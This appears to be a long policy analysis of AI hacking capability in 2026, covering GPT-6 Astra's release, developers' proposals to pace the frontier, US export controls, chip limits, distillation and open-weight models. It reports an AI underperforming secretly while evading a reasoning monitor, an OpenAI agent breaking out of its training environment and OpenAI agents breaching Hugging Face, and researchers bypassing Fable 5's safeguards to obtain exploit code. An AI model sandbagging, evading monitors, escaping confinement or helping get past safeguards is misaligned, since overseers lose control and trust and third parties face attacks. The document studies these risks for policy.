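OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced hacking tasks, including writing exploits to prove that a flaw is real. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, but OpenAI planned to give more defenders vetted access through Daybreak Blue.

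In OpenAI's tests, the completion rate for requests to write a demonstration exploit was 2.4% with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. For simulated attacks of the kind that companies commission on their own systems, the rates were 7.4% and 76.9%. For tasks in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities, the rate with Daybreak Blue was 100%.

The public version of Astra had stronger safeguards than Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests designed to defeat its refusal training, compared with 59% for Sol. Separate systems monitored for harmful output and could block it, and accounts that seemed risky got a stricter version. Four outside firms looked for serious jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's automated searches found new methods of getting help with exploits, and OpenAI then tried to block them.

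OpenAI gave less assurance that it could detect misbehaviour by Astra itself. In one test, it told Astra to underperform secretly and evade detection. A monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. After the Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, OpenAI's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient and released Astra.

In its announcements of 7 August, 1 September and 3 September, OpenAI did not cite a competitor's release as a reason for its decisions. On 28 August, the day OpenAI restarted its large training run, Z.ai published the weights of the poorly safeguarded GLM-5.3, which gave OpenAI a plausible case for using its exception at the High level. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards instead, which counts against the idea that such an exception must lead to lower standards.

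Z.ai's release was an easy test of whether OpenAI would keep its safeguards, though. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 100% for Astra, so its release gave OpenAI no reason to relax the safeguards on what Astra alone could do. Competition may also have influenced how quickly OpenAI finished its safety work, as it probably influenced the timing of Fable 5. OpenAI's statements neither support this nor rule it out.

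### The AI Security Institute's test in December

Outside evidence of what OpenAI was holding back came on 1 December in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes tests on Zero Energy, a new simulated company network. The network's designers considered likely threats, had the security design reviewed, and did not deliberately plant any route for an attacker, so a model had to find its own way in.

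GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model, broke into the network in all 12 attempts. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) says the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

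The institute had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with Astra. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the set-up gave the model an advantage at the start. A real company might notice an intruder within five hours. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still saw the result as a reason for organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

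An equivalent open-weight model would give attackers this ability without the safeguards. If open-weight models continue to trail by six to seven months, one as good as GPT-6 Astra will appear in March or April 2027. OpenAI could then consider using its exception for a Critical model, and the decision would depend mainly on whether its leaders judged that weaker safeguards would add to the overall risk.

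## Proposals for developers to hold back together

OpenAI has an exception in its policy because it cannot count on its rivals' caution. If all the leading developers accepted the same limits, none would need to weaken its safeguards or hurry a release to keep up with a less careful rival. In late November and early December 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI made several proposals for shared limits. Most would slow the development of new models rather than their release. None has yet brought in the Chinese open-weight developers, who seem most likely to end the next head start.

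### Anthropic's three delays

In September, Anthropic's chief executive had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry needed to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026). He wanted companies to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and he wanted democratic governments and industry to govern the pace together. He also wanted the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

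On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced three delays that Anthropic would accept without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable.

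Amodei's reasons for the training delay were to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights, not to give defenders more time. If only the leader delays training, the head start can shrink, because defenders also get the model later. For example, if a leader gives defenders a new model in month 0 and a rival, working independently, publishes the weights of an equivalent one in month 6, defenders have a six-month head start, which a delay by the leader alone would shorten.

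| Who waits six weeks | Defenders get access in month | Attackers get access in month | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 6 | 6 months |
| The leader, before training | 1.5 | 6 | 4.5 months |
| Both, before training | 1.5 | 7.5 | 6 months |
| The rival, before publishing | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 months |

The head start grows only if the rival delays publishing. If the rival relies on copying the leader's model, a training delay by the leader pushes back the start and end of the head start equally, so it stays at six months.

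The six weeks may still help defenders. If other developers also wait, maintainers get more time, before anyone has a stronger model, to repair the flaws that existing models have found. Better protection of the weights also makes theft less likely to end the head start before any rival releases a model.

The pause on general release affects attackers' access more directly. Anthropic can keep a new model away from people who might bypass its safeguards and from rivals who might copy its outputs, while still giving it to chosen defenders. As with Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic has tied wider release to the quality of its safeguards rather than to a date. But Anthropic decides when those safeguards are good enough, and the pause does not bind any other company.

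### The estimate of two to three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its quantitative model of AI progress to estimate what Anthropic's delays would achieve. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of its length. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The figure is probably so small mainly because research continues during the delay. The training run that starts in January can use whatever Anthropic's researchers have learned since November, so the resulting model should be better than one started in November would have been.

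The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the group's model, as long as it stays in force while AI takes over AI research. It would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei also wants a law imposing a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. Each model helps build the next, so the waits add up, whereas the training delay happens only once.

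These figures do not measure a head start in hacking. Lifland's milestones are about research and office work, and a dangerous jump in exploit writing could come well before either milestone. The forecast is also about when somebody first builds a capability, whereas a head start is the gap between when defenders get it and when attackers do. That gap stays the same if both dates move by three days, or by three months.

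### A shared limit on how well models predict text

OpenAI's proposal, published on the same day as Amodei's, is meant for every leading developer. *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. It had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, when one of its agents broke out of an isolated training environment, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

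Altman and Brockman left out most of what would make their proposal an agreement. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the post, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh for an opening proposal, but the proposal does not yet require any company to withhold anything.

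OpenAI did suggest a yardstick. Its chief scientist had made the case for one eight days earlier: Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. A model reads a text of *T* tokens and, before each one, assigns probabilities to what might come next. If *p*ₜ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its average loss is

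*L* = −(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*ₜ,

and its perplexity is *e*^*L*. Lower is better. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He also published OpenAI's figures, although they show competitors how far the company has progressed.

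Developers would first have to agree on how to measure models against a shared limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split each word into many more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its loss per token is 0.69. If the other splits it into 1,800, its loss per token is 0.50, and it appears to have passed a limit that the first has only just reached. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, provided that both developers used the same passage and neither had trained on it.

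Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he objected that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of what loss misses. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

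For hacking, Kaplan's first objection is close to decisive. GLM-5.3 was far better than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits, but it used the same base model and so had the same pretraining loss. Even if Z.ai had agreed to a limit on pretraining loss, the release that ended the head start on exploit writing would have gone ahead. Pachocki's "other measurements" could include hacking tests, and any limit on hacking ability would have to depend almost entirely on those measurements.

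Kaplan mainly wants to prevent AI systems from improving their successors without human oversight, and Pachocki mainly wants people to be able to monitor what models do. A limit on development suits those aims because the danger begins before any release.

### Withholding results instead of models

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. The companies restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

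This kind of secrecy hinders defenders less than withholding a model does. A program's maintainer has to know about a flaw to repair it, but a company can replace vulnerable cryptography without knowing what is wrong with it. The US standards agency, NIST, has already approved post-quantum methods as replacements. These are designed to resist future quantum computers and rest on different mathematics, which the discoveries do not affect. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, on 2 December urged organisations to switch as soon as possible.

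Switching still takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own migration by several years but still expect to finish only in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after the statement. Most organisations will probably take longer. Migration also cannot protect encrypted messages that an attacker has already recorded and may be able to read later.

Only the US government can check what the companies have withheld. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to it and consulted it on what to disclose and when. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) issued a notice calling the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat.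 These statements may be compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but the public cannot tell how urgent the danger is.

A third laboratory could still find the same weaknesses even if the two companies stay silent. Both made such discoveries within months, which suggests that others could too, though the two may not have found the same things. Attackers can also use the warnings to narrow a model's search, though defenders need the same information to decide what to replace. The companies named no algorithm, but Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk.

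*The New York Times* reported in early December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies announced no pause in their joint statement. They defended the research by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and added that "American labs are not the only research labs".

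They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a research pause would have the same effect as the leader's training delay in the table. Defenders would learn of each weakness later, and a foreign rival would find it just as soon. The argument for a pause is that spies could steal each new finding. Keeping the work in a small, well-guarded team might reduce that risk without stopping the research, so that part of the NSA's reported request is easier to defend.

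### An agreed trigger for pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more definite scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. They then study the capability and take precautions, and resume the paused work only once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

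Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. Developers might pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement to pause under stated conditions. They might also all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth version, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

Under such an agreement, Mythos Preview's results would have triggered a pause in the spring of 2026. OpenAI would have had to hold back GPT-5.5, which it instead released in April. That would have lengthened the head start over attackers who could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards. But Z.ai would still have released GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, unless it had also signed or had depended on learning from OpenAI's public models.

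The companies already have a channel for the notifications. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Under a 2025 agreement, its members can share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing this information can let other members start preparing earlier, but the agreement doesn't oblige any of them to withhold a model, and all six companies are American.

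### Competition law

American competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to produce less. A pact among the leading AI companies to delay their best products could look much like such an agreement. Safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down the engineers' rule against competitive bidding and rejected their argument that price competition would endanger the public. Alaga and Schuett singled out competition law as an obstacle their scheme would have to overcome.

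Some critics suspect that these proposals are partly meant to escape antitrust law. POP RDI; RET;'s *dario, please!* (2026), a hostile post on a personal blog, accuses Amodei of seeking an antitrust waiver for the leading laboratories and regulation of their open-weight competitors. The suspicion is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere, because companies that sell closed models would profit if nobody could publish weights. A pact against publishing dangerous weights would lengthen a defensive head start the most, but it would also look the most like an attempt to shut out competitors if the sellers of closed models wrote it.

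Companies could avoid the legal problem by each deciding alone whether to hold back. Amodei announced Anthropic's delays without asking any rival for a promise, and Kaplan says laboratories could adopt Pachocki's limits individually. Similar decisions are generally lawful if the companies reach them independently. But then no company has a promise to rely on, and each has a reason to stop waiting as soon as it expects another to release.

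Companies could also ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement, or ask Congress for an exemption. A narrow agreement would have the best chance with either. If developers agreed only on which hacking tests to run and what safeguards a model needs after failing them, they could still compete on price, quality and how quickly they meet the standard. The joint cryptography statement probably raises fewer problems, because the companies are withholding research findings rather than products and have consulted the government throughout.

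### Checking that others comply

Anyone can see when a developer has published a model's weights, but by then it is too late to undo the release. Breaching a training limit does less immediate harm, but rivals can't see it because it happens inside the company.

Amodei's answer is to let outsiders monitor developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations to monitor such figures and report incidents. The figures on computing power could help enforce the kind of cap Lifland prefers, on the computing that companies use for AI research. None of the three measurements would show whether a model had become dangerous at hacking, so an agreement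 about head starts would need separate tests for that.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an early outside evaluation with unusually high access to the company. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose when redactions affected its findings. A rival deciding whether to hold back would therefore have to trust METR's judgment without seeing much of the evidence behind it.

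A shared auditor, as in one of Alaga and Schuett's versions, would partly solve this. It could run the same private hacking tests on every model and tell the other companies only whether a model had passed, so they would not have to exchange secrets. The auditor would still need a way to make companies act on a failure. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticises Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and banking regulators, because regulators are effective only when backed by serious government penalties. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Bad publicity can also be a penalty, particularly for a company with shareholders, but it is unlikely to outweigh the revenue from a major model.

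### Developers outside the agreement

According to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported the September call to slow down, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it more cautiously. All three run Western laboratories. By weakest-link reasoning, their restraint gives defenders no further head start once an outside developer releases an equivalent model.

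An agreement that leaves out one developer may still be valuable until that developer releases. If four rivals each have a 10% chance of releasing in any given month, the chance that all are still holding back after six months is only 8%. If three of them join a pact and keep to it, only the fourth might release, and the chance rises to 53%. An incomplete agreement is therefore useful when nobody knows who will release first, but not if the outsider was always going to be first.

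*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If those figures are right, a pact among American companies that held perfectly could stretch a head start from a few months to between six months and a year. It would have achieved less with Mythos Preview. Z.ai released a partial equivalent after 143 days, and no American company had published the weights of one before then, so a pact could only have kept guarded models such as GPT-5.5 off the market.

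A pact can also make staying outside it more attractive, since a developer that releases while the others wait may win their customers. Lifland thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower progress, and concludes that American companies' lead is too short to manage without an international agreement. Amodei has more confidence in setting an example. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in them.

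Z.ai's two-week delay in August, which partly imitated Project Glasswing, is some evidence that American restraint can influence Chinese developers. But a much longer delay would have risked losing users to Moonshot and DeepSeek, and a pact among American companies would not have prevented that.

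## Government limits on releases, chips and foreign developers

A government can force a developer to hold back a model, which rival companies cannot do to one another. The United States did this to Anthropic in June 2026, and four days later Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. American officials could not order a company in Beijing to wait, so they have mostly tried to slow Chinese developers indirectly, by limiting the chips those companies can buy and the American models they can copy.

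### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to chosen defenders on 9 June. Three days later, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick sent it a letter. According to Bloomberg's account, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it announced that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

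The government did not publish the letter. Bullock (2026), who read it, wrote in *BIS's legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access* that it was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that certain exports need a licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the department this power. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never on this scale. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this letter an unprecedented use of export law because it applied to people merely using a model.

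In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties questioned the order. They understood that Lutnick had relied on a rule about exports that might serve a foreign military's intelligence work, which fits Bloomberg's description of the letter. They asked what facts supported that finding, whether the department had skipped the public notice the law requires before it controls an emerging technology, and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability.

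Anthropic's evidence suggests that it was easy to find other models that could do the work that prompted the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5.

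Officials complained about Anthropic's conduct as well as the flaw. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official as saying that the company's response to the concerns had damaged the government's trust.

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, dated 26 June, in which Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. It had also promised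 the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

### When Z.ai released GLM-5.2

Published dates for GLM-5.2 range from 13 to 17 June. Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026) explains most of the difference: Z.ai opened the model to paying subscribers on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June. CAISI (2026) also gives 16 June. GMT8 Press' *GLM-5.2 is online and open source today* (2026) dates the announcement to 17 June, probably because it was already 17 June in China. The right date for a head start is 16 June, because Z.ai could monitor the model's users and cut them off until it published the weights.

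| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to chosen defenders | Not yet released |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone | Not yet released |
| 13 June | Off | Off | Open to Z.ai's subscribers |
| 16 June | Off | Off | Anyone can download it |
| 26 June | Off | Approved organisations may return | Anyone can download it |
| 1 July | Open to the public | Open to approved US organisations | Anyone can download it |

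### What the order changed for attackers

The order probably changed very little for attackers. Fable 5 had been passing hacking requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale throughout. The order hurt only attackers who could have bypassed Fable 5's classifiers during the 19 days it was off, and by the end of June nobody was known to have found a universal jailbreak. Meanwhile, anyone could download GLM-5.2 and remove its safeguards. GLM-5.2 was weaker than Mythos 5, so it did not end the head start, but Z.ai would have released it whatever Lutnick did.

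Defenders lost more, since organisations with Mythos 5 went without it for two weeks, though they could presumably go back to Mythos Preview because the order did not apply to Anthropic's other models. Foreign defenders waited longer, because Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its international partners when the controls ended. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at Americans "cutting each other off left and right".

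A limit on every American developer would have been more useful than a limit on one. The government moved partway towards this in June, when it also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to vetted partners first (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). But these were improvised requests. The president's order of 2 June on AI and cybersecurity did not even require companies to share information about their newest models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). A limit on all American developers would also have left Z.ai free to publish GLM-5.3 in August.

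### Chips and the compute gap

Export controls on chips can slow every developer in a country at once, including those that publish weights. The hardware gap between China and the United States is large. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) includes an estimate from 6 November that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 in early 2028.

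One site is limited evidence about a whole country, but the figures for chip production support the same conclusion. AI chips need fast memory called HBM, which Huawei struggles to get. Epoch AI estimates the ratio of Nvidia's usable HBM to Huawei's, and how many times more computing Nvidia gets from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia's lead in total computing.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
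|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing per gigabyte | nearly 3 times | 9 times |
| Total computing (the product) | about 200 times | about 100 times |

Chinese developers can also use Nvidia chips when Washington allows the sales. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. The gap therefore depends heavily on American policy.

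Yet Chinese open-weight models trail by only four to seven months on hacking tests. This is partly because methods improve, so a follower needs less computing than the leader did. Another reason may be that developers can improve hacking skills by further training a base model they already have. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, which is much better at writing exploits than Kimi K3, even though Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many. Controls that only made bigger base models harder to train would not have prevented GLM-5.3's jump in exploit writing.

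That further training also uses chips, though Z.ai has not disclosed how many. About two months passed between GLM-5.2 and the announcement of GLM-5.3. If the training took all of that time, tighter controls that halved Z.ai's computing power would have delayed the model by two months. If the training took only one month, and staff spent the other building practice tasks and testing, the delay would have been one month. Either delay would have helped defenders more than the two weeks for which Z.ai held back the weights. But officials would have had to tighten the controls long beforehand, because chips already in China keep working.

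Chinese developers are also learning to manage without American chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them, and Z.ai had GLM-5.2 running on domestic hardware the day it was released. Chip controls may do more to delay models that need a much stronger base than GLM-5.3 did. They don't stop a criminal outside China from renting a server to run weights that are already public.

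### Copying from American models

American officials also blame distillation for the short lag. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using it to copy Anthropic's work, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The administration alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) calls the allegation technically weak and quotes Nathan Lambert, who thought the timing made training on Fable 5 unlikely.

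The dates support Lambert. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Fable 5 first went on sale, and Fable 5 was switched off for about half of that time. That left about 18 days to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them, which is enough for some last-minute copying but hardly enough to build a whole model around it. If Moonshot did copy Fable 5, the June order cut the time it had to do so by about half, which may be the strongest argument for the order.

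The evidence against Z.ai is no stronger. Researchers at Graphistry, which had tested GLM-5.2 on security work, suggested that the model "may be" an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. The timing is more plausible here, because GPT-5.5 had been on sale for about seven weeks. But similar answers from two models are weak evidence of distillation, since a developer can pick up another model's text by training on recent web pages.

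Withholding a model prevents this kind of copying because developers without access cannot train on its answers. Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available, and no public evidence suggests that Z.ai had access to it. Even so, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to it at writing browser exploits within five months.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai used AI agents to build many of the simulated workspaces in which its model practised. For coding tasks, a separate agent checked that each task was solvable and then graded the model's attempts. Z.ai counted a grader's verdict only if the grader had accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. A model trained this way learns from whether its own attempts succeed. The method suits exploits well because a program can check whether an attack has taken control of its target. A rival that uses it needs chips,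 practice targets and time, but not answers from the leader's model.

Z.ai may still have used distillation, since developers can also distil during this kind of further training and Z.ai has not disclosed its data. It can hardly have got all of GLM-5.3's skill at writing exploits from Opus 4.8, which is worse at it. GPT-5.6 Sol is better at it and had been on general sale for 36 days when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, but its safeguards blocked much of the work that would have been useful to copy. Practice probably explains most of the gain, and copying may have helped a little.

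The US government has so far done more to detect distillation than to punish it. In an April memo, the White House promised to help developers share information and spot unauthorised copying (Bloomberg Government, *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals*, 2026). A House proposal reported the same month would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that copy AI models and consider sanctions against them (Bloomberg Government, *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms*, 2026). A Senate bill with a similar aim was introduced on 5 August and sent to committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5252 (119th) Legislative Design*, 2026). These measures might slow a developer that relies on copying, but they would not have blocked the route that Z.ai seems to have taken.

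### Proposals to ban or test open weights

Some officials wanted to act against the Chinese models themselves. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the administration considered putting several Chinese labs on a trade blacklist, warning American companies against using their models, and letting companies host the models only if they guaranteed security. Kimi K3's success revived these ideas. In response, 179 AI companies signed a letter against restricting Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* reports that the administration backed off for the time being.

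A ban would have been hard to enforce. The Atlantic Council asks how it would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, or to a modified version hosted in Europe. A ban would also have hurt defenders more than criminals, because criminals would have kept their copies while most law-abiding defenders deleted theirs. It could have lengthened a head start only if the threat of losing American users had persuaded a Chinese developer to publish later.

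Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the most prominent warning about GLM-5.3, but he did not ask for a ban either. In *The Defender's Window*, he told companies to repair their systems before the weights came out. He had asked a public OpenAI model to examine his own website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. A simple site with one owner is about the easiest case, and he was recommending his own company's products. Still, his advice at least suited the two weeks that defenders had.

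Other proposals would require tests before release. *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes allowing any model, American or foreign, onto the American market only after it passes checks for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. Demis Hassabis has suggested an industry body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and a bill in Congress would have CAISI run a network of approved auditors. Anthropic, which did not sign the industry letter, also favours testing all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

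A testing rule could lengthen the head start if a Chinese developer cared enough about American customers to wait for the result. But an open-weight model with GLM-5.3's abilities probably could not pass a strict hacking test, because any user can strip out its safeguards. The rule would then effectively ban the strongest open models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that hardly anyone proposes such a ban outright, though a few people favour policies that would end open-weight releases. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes "selective openness" as a middle way, with the degree of access matched to the risk. For a model that is good at hacking, that might mean giving software maintainers the weights some months before everyone else, provided the weights did not leak.

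The testing framework that the White House completed in August is voluntary, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it explicitly does not restrict open models once developers have released them. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down dangerous models. A company might be able to shut down a closed model, but it cannot shut down copies of an open model on other people's machines. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that, for now, each developer decides alone whether to publish.

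### Why defenders want open models

Hugging Face's experience in July is the best evidence for openness. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, the company had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. None of the stolen passwords or attack data in the log left the company.

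Vetted access could solve part of this problem. Brockman advises security teams to apply for OpenAI's less restricted model before they need it, and to practise using it. But these teams must still send sensitive data to another company and rely on it to keep the model available. Anthropic's customers discovered in June that a government could cut off access to a closed model within hours, a risk that a foreign hospital that had downloaded GLM-5.2 did not face.

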